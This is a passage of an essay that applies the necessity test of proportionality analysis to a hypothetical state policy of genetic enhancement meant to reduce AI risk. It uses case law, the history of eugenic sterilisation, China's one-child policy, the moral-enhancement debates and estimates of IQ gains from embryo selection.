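Supporters of an enhancement policy could describe its aim at several levels. They could name the final goal or a subgoal, meaning a specific result through which the policy serves a wider aim.

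| Stated aim | Measures that could compete with enhancement |
|---|---|
| Lower the chance of an AI catastrophe | Pauses, compute governance, research funding, recruitment |
| Find a lasting solution, one that ends the risk instead of postponing it | Research funding and recruitment, with a pause perhaps providing the time |
| Have more people capable of the hardest alignment research | Recruitment, training, other ways of raising ability |
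| Raise the inherited intelligence of the next generation | None |

If a court describes a law's purpose so specifically that only that law can achieve it, the government is guaranteed to win. For example, a ban on genome editing looks necessary if its aim is an unaltered genome. According to Bilchitz, Barak accepts that less drastic means become harder to find as a court describes the purpose more specifically, and he recommends using the purpose that the law itself designates. Bilchitz points out that judges usually have to construct that purpose from what the legislature said and did.

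The government should have to keep the same aim throughout proportionality analysis. If it cites human extinction at the first step to justify limiting a right, it should not be able to switch to "a more intelligent generation" at the third step, when someone proposes a pause in AI development as a less restrictive alternative. It could choose the narrower aim from the start, but it would then have to justify limiting parents' rights for the sake of more intelligent children without appealing to AI risk.

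The second description should be taken more seriously, since a government could sincerely want more than the time that a pause provides. A court could accept this aim as genuine, but it would still have to ask why only enhanced people could find such a solution.

### Whether cost counts

On Barak's reading, an alignment research programme that cost more than the enhancement policy would not make the policy unnecessary, however little the programme restricted rights.

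American judges have been more willing to consider alternatives that require public spending. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court applied the least restrictive means test in the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993. Federal rules required many employers to provide health insurance that covered contraceptives, and the owners of Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, objected to four of them on religious grounds. The Court ruled for the owners, five to four. Justice Alito wrote for the majority that the most straightforward alternative would be for the government to pay for the four contraceptives itself.

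Alito wrote that the ruling did not depend on this suggestion, because the government had already arranged for insurers to cover the employees of religious non-profits that objected, and could extend the arrangement to companies. Justice Kennedy, whose vote the majority needed, stressed in a separate opinion that the case did not require the government to create a new programme. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, asked where "let the government pay" would stop, and whether the public would also have to pay if an employer had a religious objection to the minimum wage.

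Ginsburg's worry is reasonable, since the state could avoid almost any burden on a right by spending enough money. But Barak's reading has the stranger result that a government can pass the necessity test by pointing to a very small saving. *Williams* suggests a sensible middle position, in which judges give weight to limited resources but can still expect the state to spend some money.

If a government considers human extinction grave enough to override parents' choices about their children, it can hardly also claim that a larger research budget is too expensive, unless the extra cost would be enormous or the money would otherwise prevent a comparable harm.

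### How much each measure limits rights

Bilchitz argues that a court has to know what a right is for to judge how seriously a law limits it. A law may affect the centre of a right or only its edge. He mentions Alexy's scale of minor, moderate and serious interferences, which is rough but probably as precise as the subject allows. Compulsory embryo selection would be a serious interference on any such scale, but people may rank some milder policies differently depending on whether they count options or weigh their value.

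In the chocolate case, the ban and the label burdened the same companies, whereas enhancement and its alternatives burden different people. Compulsory selection would limit the freedom of parents, while a pause would limit the freedom of AI developers to do business and of researchers to study what they like. The test, as usually worded, is unclear about how to compare burdens on different groups.

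Premise 4 should count everyone's rights, including those of AI developers. *Oakes* refers to "the right or freedom in question". If that means only the reproductive right, every alternative outside reproduction is automatically milder, and premise 4 is true almost by definition. That reading can't be correct, since a government could then imprison every AI researcher in the country and call this the less restrictive option because it left parents alone. The German wording avoids the problem by referring to fundamental rights in general.

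Barak's wording errs in the opposite direction. If an alternative may differ only by limiting the original right less, then the test excludes any alternative that places a new burden on other people, however light. A pause could never make enhancement unnecessary under this test, even if it worked better and only delayed a few companies' products. Research grants and voluntary recruitment would avoid this problem because they restrict nobody's rights, but they would still have to meet his cost condition.

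### Comparing the results

When one measure works better and another restricts less, courts choose between them at different steps of the proportionality test, depending on whether they read necessity strictly or moderately. Barak applied the strict reading in his opinion for the Supreme Court of Israel in *Beit Sourik Village Council v. Government of Israel* (2004). Palestinian villagers challenged about 40 kilometres of the planned separation barrier north-west of Jerusalem under the law of military occupation and Israeli administrative law, both of which include a proportionality test.

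For one stretch, the military commander wanted the barrier to enclose Jebel Muktam, a hill that overlooks a main road. Former senior officers from the Council for Peace and Security, an Israeli group, testified that the army could safely leave the hill outside, and proposed a route that took much less from the villages. The judges gave special weight to the commander's opinion because he was responsible for security, so they assumed that the other route would be less secure. They concluded that the commander's route passed the necessity test because no milder route served the purpose to a similar extent.

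The route failed at the next step. It would have separated more than 13,000 farmers from thousands of dunams of land (each about a quarter of an acre) and tens of thousands of trees. The farmers would have needed permits to reach their fields through a few gates. The Supreme Court of Israel compared the two routes and called the difference in security "minute" compared with the difference in harm. It annulled the orders for that stretch.

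Bilchitz would have decided the case at the necessity stage. The villagers had an alternative route that gave Israelis real and substantial security and did far less damage, so on his moderate reading the commander's route was unnecessary. The necessity test therefore involves some weighing, because a court has to decide whether the gain for rights makes up for the loss in effectiveness.

The villagers win on both readings, but Dieter Grimm, a former judge of Germany's Constitutional Court, thinks the difference is more than one of labels. He criticises Canadian judges for weighing values under the heading of necessity, which sounds like a factual matter, and says that mixing the steps makes results less predictable. Bilchitz replies that necessity was never purely factual. He also thinks the weighing it involves is narrower than full balancing, because a court only compares feasible measures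 by their effectiveness and their effect on rights.

Bilchitz claims more support from Canadian law than the majority opinion in *Hutterian Brethren* provides. Writing for the majority, McLachlin quoted Barak with approval and left the weighing of effects to the final step. Justice LeBel, in dissent, came closer to Bilchitz's view when he wrote that an alternative might be legitimate even if it did not fully achieve the objective.

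Balancing is a separate step on either reading. Grimm imagines a law that lets the police shoot someone dead when this is the only way to protect property. The law is suitable, and it is necessary because nothing milder would save the property, but it is still indefensible because a life is worth more. Compulsory enhancement could likewise be necessary and still fail at the balancing step because of what it did to parents and children.

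For the argument against enhancement, the choice of reading changes what its supporters have to prove. On the strict reading premise 3 stands as written, and one of the alternatives must reduce the risk at least as much as enhancement. If it falls slightly short, the argument can no longer rest on necessity alone. On the moderate reading both premises become more forgiving:

- **Premise 1, moderate version.** The policy is justified only if no milder measure would reduce the risk substantially, with a shortfall small enough for the rights it spares.
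- **Premise 3, moderate version.** At least one of the alternatives would do this.

The moderate version seems better. It directly addresses the trade-off a government would face, and it does not let a policy pass just because it is very slightly more effective. But it helps opponents of enhancement less than they might expect, because the stakes are so high. In a world of about eight billion people, one percentage point of extinction risk corresponds to 80 million expected deaths, so a gap in effectiveness that would be minute for a barrier around a hill could be enormous here. If the estimates were reliable, even a judge applying the moderate version might require a less restrictive alternative to be almost as effective. If they were mostly guesswork, a claimed advantage of one percentage point would be a poor reason to override anyone's rights.

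### A judge can always imagine something milder

US Supreme Court Justice Harry Blackmun distrusted the test, writing in 1979 that a judge would be "unimaginative indeed" if he could not think of something a little less drastic in almost any case, and so find an excuse to strike a law down. Bilchitz illustrates the problem with a German rule that made tobacco companies print health warnings on cigarette packets. Alexy treats the rule as obviously justified, but Bilchitz notes that the companies could have paid for a public education campaign instead, or that the warning could have been slightly smaller. A judge who took the strict test literally might therefore have to reject a sensible law.

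Alexy answers that the test leaves the legislature plenty of choice, since it only bans "unnecessary sacrifices" of rights. Bilchitz objects that the legislature's next attempt would have to be the mildest measure possible, or it would fail too. This is true only if the legislature keeps the same level of protection. It could also seek more protection and restrict more, or accept less and restrict less, and the derivation would allow either if no milder measure protected as well. Alexy is right that some choice remains, although there may be very little at any given level of protection.

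Other replies lower the standard of evidence. Canadian judges have asked only for a "reasonable basis" for thinking that a measure is necessary, because public policy often relies on incomplete data and educated guesses. Alexy proposes a sliding scale, on which a more serious interference requires greater certainty about the facts used to justify it. This would suit enhancement well. A government could pay for voluntary embryo selection on fairly weak evidence that it would help with AI, but it would need very good evidence to compel anyone. Bilchitz worries that if courts keep a strict test but relax the standard of evidence, nobody will be sure what the evidence has to prove.

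Judges can also defer to the legislature. The German court in the cannabis case left lawmakers some discretion to decide what was necessary, depending on the subject and the interests involved. In 1995 the Supreme Court of Canada said that it would not reject a law merely because it could think of a better one, if the law fell "within a range of reasonable alternatives". But it warned that a law might fail if the government could not explain why it had not chosen a "significantly less intrusive and equally effective measure". The court repeated both points in *Hutterian Brethren*. The word "significantly" answers much of Blackmun's objection, since a slightly smaller warning on a packet is not significantly less intrusive. Bilchitz thinks that broader deference defeats the purpose of the test, because it leaves the decision with the body whose law is being challenged.

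His own solution is to have each side present its leading alternatives and to require the judges to explain why they reject any of them as infeasible. This seems the most practical answer to Blackmun, and it fits the dispute about enhancement. People have already proposed pauses, compute governance, research funding and recruitment, so judges would not need to invent alternatives. Blackmun's objection would have more force if an opponent of enhancement relied on an ideal treaty that no government had considered.

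### How Strasbourg uses the test

The European Court of Human Rights has no settled version of the test. In *Mouvement Raëlien Suisse v. Switzerland* (2012), it said that authorities limiting a right must choose the means that cause "the least possible prejudice" to it, which sounds as strict as anything in German law. Lavrysen's *On sledgehammers and nutcrackers* (2018) found that the judges were still moving between a substantive version, which obliges the state to adopt the milder measure, and a procedural version, which obliges it only to consider doing so.

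Both the substantive rule and the duty to consider alternatives appear in a 2018 European Court of Human Rights case against Turkey. Security forces had killed the children of Gülbahar and Yusuf Özer, and the governor refused to let the parents bury them in the city of Siirt because of disturbances at the cemetery. The parents proposed another city. The authorities rejected this without giving reasons and buried the bodies at night in a third place, without the parents or a religious ceremony. The Court stated the substantive rule, that no less damaging alternative may exist, but criticised the authorities mainly for failing to consider one.

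Judge Lemmens agreed that Turkey had violated the parents' rights but objected to the substantive rule. He wrote that the rule, taken literally, leaves a state only one lawful option, when several might be compatible with human rights. He would normally treat the failure to adopt a milder measure as one factor among others. But for a measure this "egregious", he thought the failure even to consider alternatives was enough to decide the case.

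The necessity test has occasionally decided a case by itself. In Luxembourg, an investigating judge ordered a search of a newspaper's offices to find out who had written an article signed "Domingos Martins". The official list of journalists included someone with a very similar name who worked for that newspaper. The European Court held that the judge could have used a milder way to confirm the author's identity, and found a violation of the right to respect for the home without a separate balancing exercise. Strasbourg Observers (2013), a legal blog, called this approach very exceptional. The Court usually treats the availability of milder means as one consideration in the overall balance.

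de Hert (2024), in *Proportionality in modern regulatory states confused about priorities*, sees the same looseness across European courts. He argues that scholars describe an orderly test which judges like to cite but often don't follow. Some lawyers want more discipline. Writing about climate activists who took down official portraits of the French president, Dejean de la Bâtie (2025), in *Ludes v. France*, called for a strong necessity test to protect protesters from criminal punishment.

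Scholars also still debate whether the test concerns "less" or "least" intrusive means. Dekhuijzen and De Hert (2025) discuss this in relation to data protection in *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing*, where they think that rulings of the European Union's Court of Justice have given some clarity but left questions open. The two versions are logically equivalent, because if any milder and equally effective measure defeats a law, only the mildest such measure can survive. They differ in practice because a court that asks about "less" intrusive means can consider only the few alternatives in front of it, while a court that asks for the "least" intrusive means has to consider all of them. The argument against enhancement needs only the "less" version, since one milder and equally effective alternative is enough.

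Premise 1 as written is therefore stronger than the Strasbourg case law reliably supports. A state that compelled parents to use embryo selection without examining any other way to reduce AI risk would probably lose, even before a judge as cautious as Lemmens. It would have a better chance at this step if it had seriously examined the alternatives and given good reasons for rejecting them, even if the judge preferred one of them.

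### The test in public health ethics

Premise 1 is also a claim about ethics, and public health ethicists have reached a similar rule without relying on any constitution. James Childress and colleagues, in *Public Health Ethics* (2002), set out five conditions that a health policy should meet before it overrides a moral consideration such as liberty or privacy:

- **Effectiveness.** The policy will probably protect public health.
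- **Proportionality.** Its likely benefits outweigh the moral considerations it infringes.
- **Necessity.** The goal cannot be achieved in a less morally troubling way.
- **Least infringement.** The authorities carry out the policy in the way that infringes those considerations least.
- **Public justification.** They explain the policy and their reasons for it to the people it affects.

The first two correspond to suitability and balancing. The next two distinguish between decisions that courts usually treat together. Childress and colleagues give the example of tuberculosis patients who may not finish their treatment. In choosing between policies, health officials should, other things being equal, offer incentives before they detain anyone. If they have to detain a patient, they should confine that person as little as possible. Similarly, a government might show that no other kind of policy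 could replace enhancement and still have to explain why it chose a mandate over a subsidy.

The main dispute is what officials should do if incentives would cure slightly fewer patients than detention. The courts haven't settled it, and the phrase "other things being equal" doesn't either. An ethicist, like a judge, has to choose between a strict and a moderate reading.

The requirement of public justification has no exact counterpart in the courts' test. If a government compelled parents to use embryo selection because it feared AI, this requirement would prevent it from telling them that the policy was only about healthier children. Parents who knew the real reason could ask why the government had not tried a pause in AI development first.

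## How earlier emergency arguments about reproduction handled milder alternatives

Governments have overridden people's choices about having children, often by claiming that the nation was in danger. American states sterilised people for fear of hereditary decline, and China limited many couples to one child for fear of overpopulation. More recently, philosophers have debated whether a state may compel people to undergo moral enhancement so that humanity survives. Milder measures were seriously considered only in the population debate, because an economist could compare birth rates in places that had tried different approaches.

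### Sterilisation as the kinder option

In 1924, Virginia allowed the superintendents of some state institutions to sterilise inmates with supposedly hereditary mental disabilities. The superintendent of the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded applied to sterilise Carrie Buck, a teenager with a baby daughter. Smith recounts in *Buck as (Anti)Canon* that Buck was allegedly raped by her foster mother's nephew, and that her commitment to the Colony served to cover up the pregnancy.

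Virginia compared sterilisation with a harsher alternative, confinement. In *Buck v. Bell* (1925), the Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals reasoned that Buck would otherwise have to stay in the Colony for thirty years, until she could no longer have children. After the operation, she could live in "a good home, under supervision". At the US Supreme Court, the state's lawyer, Aubrey Strode, argued that confinement already prevented her from having children, so sterilisation would "restore her to the liberty, freedom and happiness" of life outside.

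Preventing births was part of the Colony's purpose. According to the University of Virginia's Claude Moore Health Sciences Library, the law that expanded it to house people labelled "feebleminded" specifically directed the admission of women aged twelve to forty-five. Strode was therefore comparing two ways of stopping Buck from having children, and surgery could look generous next to thirty years of confinement. The necessity test requires a comparison with something milder than surgery. Buck could have lived in a supervised home without the operation, an alternative the Virginia judges came close to naming but did not consider.

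In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court allowed Carrie Buck's sterilization. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for eight of the nine judges, relied on *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, a 1905 ruling that upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination. He called its principle "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". But Massachusetts had only fined Henning Jacobson five dollars for refusing the vaccine, and the judges in his case had warned that courts might intervene if a health measure went far beyond what public safety reasonably required. Holmes could have taken this warning as a reason to ask about alternatives. Instead he argued that a country that may ask its best citizens to die for it may ask others for "lesser sacrifices". This is a poor balancing argument because it does not show that anyone needed Buck's sacrifice.

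Buck's own lawyer called no witnesses at the trial, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)*. The entry quotes the historian Paul Lombardo's remark that a bystander might have counted two lawyers for the superintendent and none for Buck. In the Supreme Court, her lawyer defended her bodily integrity and warned of a "reign of doctors", but proposed no other way to achieve the state's aim. Bilchitz wants each side in a rights case to present its leading alternatives, which works only if someone argues properly for the milder ones.

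A government could apply Strode's argument to AI by saying that compulsory embryo selection restricts people less than worldwide surveillance of computers would. That might be true, but the policy would still be unnecessary if research grants worked just as well.

### What the court scrutinised in *Skinner*

Fifteen years later, the same court struck down Oklahoma's 1935 sterilisation law, which covered people with three convictions for felonies "involving moral turpitude" but exempted embezzlers. Jack Skinner had stolen chickens once and committed armed robbery twice. His jury had to decide only whether a vasectomy would damage his general health.

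In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), US Supreme Court Justice William Douglas called marriage and procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man" and demanded "strict scrutiny" of how the state's sterilization law *classified* people. Under that law, a stranger who repeatedly stole more than $20 from a shop's till could be sterilized, while a clerk who repeatedly took the same amount from the same till could not. American lawyers now associate "strict scrutiny" with a search for less restrictive means, and Karst's *Skinner v. Oklahoma 315 U.S. 535 (1942)* describes the case as a forerunner of that later doctrine.

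Douglas expressly declined to re-examine the state's power to sterilise. He also left open whether Oklahoma could cure the law's discrimination by enlarging the class of criminals it sterilised, which might have made the law more restrictive.

Chief Justice Harlan Stone came closer to the necessity test in a separate opinion, which applied the test's reasoning to procedure. He thought Oklahoma should have given Skinner a hearing on whether his criminal tendencies were inheritable, which science had not established for any class of habitual offenders. Stone wrote that the state would sacrifice no legitimate aim by following a fair procedure. Sterilising a man without inheritable criminal tendencies would not serve the law's purpose, so a hearing would protect people like him without undermining it.

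Justice Robert Jackson agreed with both opinions and added that there are limits to the "biological experiments" a majority may conduct on a minority. None of the three justices asked whether anything short of sterilisation would have served Oklahoma's purpose, and they did not overrule *Buck*.

Smith argues that the judges in *Buck* did not recognise the state's interference with reproductive choice or examine the science. *Skinner* partly corrected both failures, but the court still did not compare sterilisation with any milder alternative.

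### China and Kerala

In his 1996 article *Fertility and Coercion*, the economist Amartya Sen compared compulsory and voluntary approaches to family planning, which the American cases had not done. He set China's one-child policy, introduced in 1979, beside the record of Kerala, a state in southern India that used no such compulsion. Kerala had voluntary family planning, good basic healthcare and unusually well-educated women. About 86 per cent of its adult women could read by 1991, compared with about 68 per cent in China. Tamil Nadu, a neighbouring state, also relied on voluntary family planning.

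| | Children per woman, 1979 | Children per woman, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Kerala | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Tamil Nadu | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Fertility fell by 0.8 children per woman in China, 1.2 in Kerala and 1.3 in Tamil Nadu. If these places were comparable, the milder measures in Kerala and Tamil Nadu would satisfy even the strict reading of the necessity test, since they worked at least as well and restricted people much less. Sen (1997), in *Population policy*, concluded more generally that giving young women more power over decisions reduces birth rates more securely than coercion, and often much faster. Young women bear most of the burden of frequent childbearing, so many of them choose smaller families when they can.

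But Kerala differs from China in many ways. It had about 29 million people in 1991, compared with more than 1.1 billion in China, and it had invested in schools for generations. A government that feared imminent overpopulation could object that it had no time to educate a generation of women first. Tamil Nadu's record weakens the objection that Kerala was a special case, but other Indian states did less well, including Bihar, where fertility hardly fell during the 1980s.

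By 1979, however, women in China already had far better access to schools and jobs than women in most of India, so some of the later decline in fertility would probably have happened without the one-child policy. The better comparison is therefore between China with the policy and China without it.

The best evidence on whether China needed the one-child policy to lower its birth rate comes from the decade before it. Chinese women had nearly six children each on average in the late 1960s and about three by 1978, so most of the decline came before the policy. In an essay published after China abandoned the policy, Amartya Sen gave more credit to family decisions and to women's schooling and employment than to the policy, as Truthdig's *Women's Progress — Not the One-Child Policy — Is What Cut Births in China* reports. When the government allowed all couples two children from 2016, births rose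 for a year and then fell again, which suggests that the law was no longer what kept families small.

But the earlier decline was only partly voluntary. During the 1970s the government campaigned for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children, and local officials often put couples under heavy pressure. The figures from before 1979 are therefore good evidence that the one-child policy added little, but weaker evidence that China could have done without pressure altogether. Sen's case for voluntary measures also depends on the evidence from Kerala and Tamil Nadu.

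Compulsion also didn't stop many Chinese families from preferring sons, a problem that law couldn't solve. Sen thought the remedy was public reasoning about equality, which had worked in South Korea, rather than "legal compulsion".

Some writers would reject the comparison because they do not think the state owes parents a milder option. In an essay on overpopulation, Kates argues that reproductive liberty is not a fundamental right, or at least not one that always prevails, and that a global agreement should strictly regulate it. She treats overpopulation as a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by using a shared resource that everyone together exhausts. Her view predicts that voluntary restraint will fail. Kerala seems to count against that prediction, since parents there had fewer children without an agreement forcing them to.

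### Compulsory moral enhancement

The closest academic parallel to the argument about AI is the case for moral bioenhancement, which means improving people's moral attitudes or motivation by biological means, such as a drug that increases empathy. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that humanity might need such a method to survive, though no safe and effective one exists.

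In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, their critic John Harris summarises their reasoning. Causing great harm is much easier than doing equal good, and scientific progress increasingly allows small groups, or even one person, to kill millions. In a population of billions, a few people will want to do so. Cognitive enhancement would make this danger worse by speeding up scientific progress.

As Harris reads them, Persson and Savulescu would put efforts to raise cognitive abilities on hold until moral enhancement was ready. This is nearly the opposite of Benson-Tilsen's view that extra intelligence should help AI safety more than it helps raw AI power. A government that wanted to enhance intelligence to save humanity would first have to explain why Persson and Savulescu were wrong.

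Persson and Savulescu briefly considered milder measures. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they called traditional moral education "probably insufficient". They had already rejected voluntary enhancement in 2008, arguing that safe moral enhancements should be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water" because those who most need them are least likely to want them (quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate). In later work they took no firm position on compulsion.

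This argument at least addresses necessity, because it explains why the milder measure would fail. If one murderer with a virus can end the world, a programme that reaches everyone except murderers is of little use. But the same reasoning doesn't support compulsory selection for intelligence. Alignment research needs some very able people but doesn't need everybody to meet a minimum standard, so a government could begin with parents who volunteer.

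Savulescu set out conditions for compulsion during the COVID-19 pandemic. Savulescu (2020), in *Good reasons to vaccinate*, argues that a state may make vaccination mandatory if:

- the threat to public health is grave;
- confidence in the vaccine's safety and effectiveness is high;
- the mandate has greater expected utility than the alternatives;
- the penalties for refusing are proportionate.

The third condition differs from the necessity test. If a mandate would prevent 100 deaths and paying people to accept the vaccine would prevent 99, the mandate has greater expected utility unless the loss of freedom and other drawbacks outweigh the one additional death prevented. A judge applying the moderate reading of the necessity test would probably find the mandate unnecessary. Savulescu still takes milder measures seriously and concludes that payment may be the better policy for a new vaccine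 whose risks worry people.

In *Mandatory Morality*, Savulescu adapts these conditions to moral enhancement. He thinks compulsion could be justified against a threat to humanity's existence if it removed only a very narrow freedom, such as the freedom to kill large numbers of innocent people. He calls this an "easy rescue", meaning a large benefit to others at a small burden to oneself. Compulsory embryo selection would not be an easy rescue, because the woman would have to undergo hormone injections and surgical egg retrieval, and the couple would lose control over which embryo became their child.

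Savulescu also distinguishes two limits on what a state may demand. Under a relative limit, the sacrifice a state may demand grows with the benefit, with no upper bound. An absolute limit rules out imposing some sacrifices on an individual, however large the benefit. The difference matters a great deal when the benefit is human survival, because almost any sacrifice looks proportionate to it. Under a relative limit, parents would have little protection beyond the necessity test.

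Vojin Rakić, a philosopher at the University of Belgrade, agrees that humanity may need moral enhancement but wants it to be voluntary. Persson and Savulescu use the term "ultimate harm" for an event that makes worthwhile life on Earth forever impossible. According to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, Rakić replies that compulsory enhancement would itself be a form of ultimate harm, because it would take away a freedom essential to being human. This seems hasty, because extinction is irreversible, whereas a society could later restore a freedom it had taken away.

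Rakić and Ćirković (2016) make a more practical case in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*. They expect that preventing existential risks by ordinary means would require strong global surveillance and coordination, which could end in totalitarian rule. They propose voluntary moral enhancement as a way to avoid both totalitarianism and extinction, so enhancement is the milder alternative in their argument. Supporters of reproductive enhancement could similarly say that letting parents choose embryos is less intrusive than inspecting the world's data centres. Premise 4 would then need more defence than its wording suggests. But Rakić and Ćirković claim only that moral enhancement might significantly lower the risks, and they cannot say when it will become feasible.

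### A secret programme that "restricts less"

By contrast, the philosopher Parker Crutchfield argues in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* that a compulsory programme should be secret rather than open. He assumes that moral enhancement is safe, effective and necessary for survival. In the open version, doctors would enhance children much as they now vaccinate them. In the secret version, children would receive the enhancement along with ordinary vaccines. Neither they nor their parents would be told, and hardly anyone else would know, perhaps not even the doctors.

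Crutchfield compares an open programme with a secret one using public health ethics, including the conditions of Childress and colleagues. He argues that some people would refuse an open programme, and the state would have to fine, isolate or imprison them. A secret programme would not need penalties because nobody could refuse it. He concludes that the secret programme restricts liberty less and satisfies the least restrictive means condition, while the open one does not.

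The amount of force a state uses is a poor measure of how restrictive a programme is. Suppose an IVF clinic secretly implants whichever embryo has the highest intelligence score. Nobody is fined or jailed, but the couple have still lost the choice. If a law openly required the same thing, they could at least protest, sue, leave the country or accept the fine. Crutchfield grants that both programmes restrict people's moral attitudes and behaviour equally. But the secret one is more restrictive because it also takes away every means of resisting.

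He also errs in counting the liberties that people would lose by dying. An open programme would reach fewer people and leave a higher risk of catastrophe, and he treats this as a further restriction on liberty. But preventing catastrophe is the programme's aim. If success in that aim also counts as a gain in liberty, a more effective measure will tend to look less restrictive for that reason alone, and the necessity test can no longer treat effectiveness and restrictiveness as separate questions.

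The condition of public justification should have ruled out the secret programme. Crutchfield concedes that a secret programme lacks transparency and could damage trust, but thinks that utility, liberty, equality and fairness outweigh these losses. He also admits that a reader who finds secret enhancement unacceptable can use his argument to conclude that compulsory enhancement is unacceptable too. That seems the better conclusion, though the reason to reject a compulsory programme is what it does to people, whether or not they find out.

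Crutchfield's comparison also leaves out most of the milder options. He doubts that voluntary enhancement would work, because volunteers are not the people to worry about. He mentions a set of separate programmes against climate change, nuclear weapons and "amok AI", but says only that it might be no easier to carry out than a secret programme. A judge applying the necessity test would ask how well those programmes could work and how much they would restrict people. Crutchfield does not need to ask these questions, because he assumed at the start that moral enhancement was necessary.

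### What a government could observe

Sen could compare China with Kerala because censuses and surveys record births. A government that relied on schools and clinics could see within a few years whether fertility was falling, and try something else if it was not. But people still disagree about how much of the fall in China's fertility the one-child policy caused.

A government trying to prevent an AI catastrophe would have much less evidence to judge its policy by. Suppose the policy halves the hazard rate, the chance of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance of getting through ten years safely rises from about 82 per cent to about 90 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe are likely either way, so they would be very weak evidence that the policy had worked. The government could not compare itself with other countries either,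 because a catastrophe on this scale would affect everyone, whatever policy their own government had chosen.

Some subgoals of reducing AI risk could be observed. Inspectors could check whether companies were obeying a pause, and a research agency could count the people it had recruited. Enhanced children would take decades to reach working age, and good test scores would not show that they had made AI any safer. For all of these measures, the claim that meeting the subgoal lowers the risk would depend on argument. On Alexy's sliding scale of evidence, that is a much bigger problem for compulsory embryo selection than for research grants.

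## How much enhancement could reduce AI risk, and when

Premise 3 compares other measures with enhancement, so applying it requires an estimate of how much enhancement would reduce AI risk. Supporters usually have in mind people more capable than almost anyone alive today, but the service parents can already buy offers a gain of a few IQ points.

### What parents gain by choosing among ten embryos

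Embryos from the same parents differ because each inherits a different random half of each parent's DNA. Genetic scores have about half as much variance among siblings as in the general population, so their standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √2. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If parents choose the highest-scoring of n embryos instead of picking one at random, they can expect to gain:

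E(n) × r × 15/√2 IQ points

E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. r is the correlation between the genetic score and IQ, and r² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains.

With ten embryos, E(n) is about 1.54. A score that explains 10 per cent of the variance has a correlation of about 0.32 with IQ. Since 15/√2 is about 10.6, the gain is 1.54 × 0.32 × 10.6, or about 5 points.

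Researchers disagree mainly about r. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, published in The Infinitesimal, a sceptical geneticist estimates that the best published scores explain 4.9 per cent of the variance and that no score of this kind could explain more than 14 per cent. In a simulation of 100,000 families, a score at that limit gave a gain of about 6 points from ten embryos. Nucleus claims to have passed the limit already. According to Radar Digital, its model explains about 19 per cent of the variation within families, and the company expects the best of ten embryos to beat an average one by 7.2 points. Its document also gives a figure of 14.3 points for the gap between the highest and lowest scorers, but parents would gain that much only if they would otherwise have picked the lowest scorer.

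A rival company, Herasight, has accused Nucleus of misleading and unreliable predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* values Herasight's own predictor at 6 to 9 extra points. An older analysis by the essayist Gwern, in *Embryo selection*, put the upper limit at 9 points from ten embryos, and the gain from the best score of 2016 at about 3. The formula reproduces most of these numbers:

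| Score | Variance explained | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best published scores, on the sceptic's figures | 4.9% | 2.7 points | 3.6 points | 4.4 points |
| The worked example | 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| The sceptic's ceiling | 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Nucleus's model | 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| Gwern's ceiling | 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 | 11.4 |

Each extra embryo adds less to the gain from selection. Parents would need about 1,000 embryos to double the gain from choosing among ten, and The Infinitesimal calls even ten healthy embryos optimistic.

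The sceptic and Nucleus could both be roughly right, because short intelligence tests are noisy. The main reasoning test in the UK Biobank, a large British health database, has thirteen questions and takes a few minutes. If only about 60 per cent of the variation in its results reflects lasting differences between people, a ceiling of 14 per cent for the test corresponds to about 23 per cent for the ability it measures. However, some variants that go with higher IQ in people who inherit them seem to go with lower IQ in children whose parents carry them but do not pass them on. Nobody has explained this well, so the scores may be distorted in ways geneticists don't yet understand.

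None of these estimates comes from following children whose parents selected them. Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 adult siblings of European ancestry. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body, found that the company had overstated its accuracy for IQ and several other traits (The Biotech Times, *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims*, 2026). Nucleus plans to appeal.

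Embryo selection could produce an average gain of 7 points even if it predicts the IQ of any particular embryo poorly. If a model explains 19 per cent of the variance in IQ, and siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, the higher-scoring of two embryos would have the higher IQ only about 64 per cent of the time.

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine advised in December 2025 that clinics should not yet offer polygenic embryo screening for disease or anything else. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a 2026 study of breast cancer scores, warns that such scores work less well among relatives and that nobody has fully tested them in embryos. The genetics researcher Porneso (2026) writes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that scientists are divided.

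If a whole generation gained five IQ points, noticeably more people would have very high IQs, though five points would not turn an average child into an alignment researcher. On a normal distribution, about one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If everybody gained five points, it would be about one in 260, nearly three times as many. (This assumes that selection adds as much to high IQs as to average ones, which nobody has shown.) If only one couple in fifty used selection, the number would rise by less than 4 per cent. With present technology, then, most of the possible benefit depends on almost every couple using IVF, and a government could hardly achieve that without compulsion.

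### The larger gains that supporters hope for

Benson-Tilsen seeks much stronger enhancement. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he describes gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius or a genius into a world-class one.

The usual proposal is to repeat the selection. Technicians would take cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, use these to make new embryos and select again. Each round produces new combinations of genes, so the gains can add up without anyone being born in between. Technicians could also edit many genes, or combine editing with selection.

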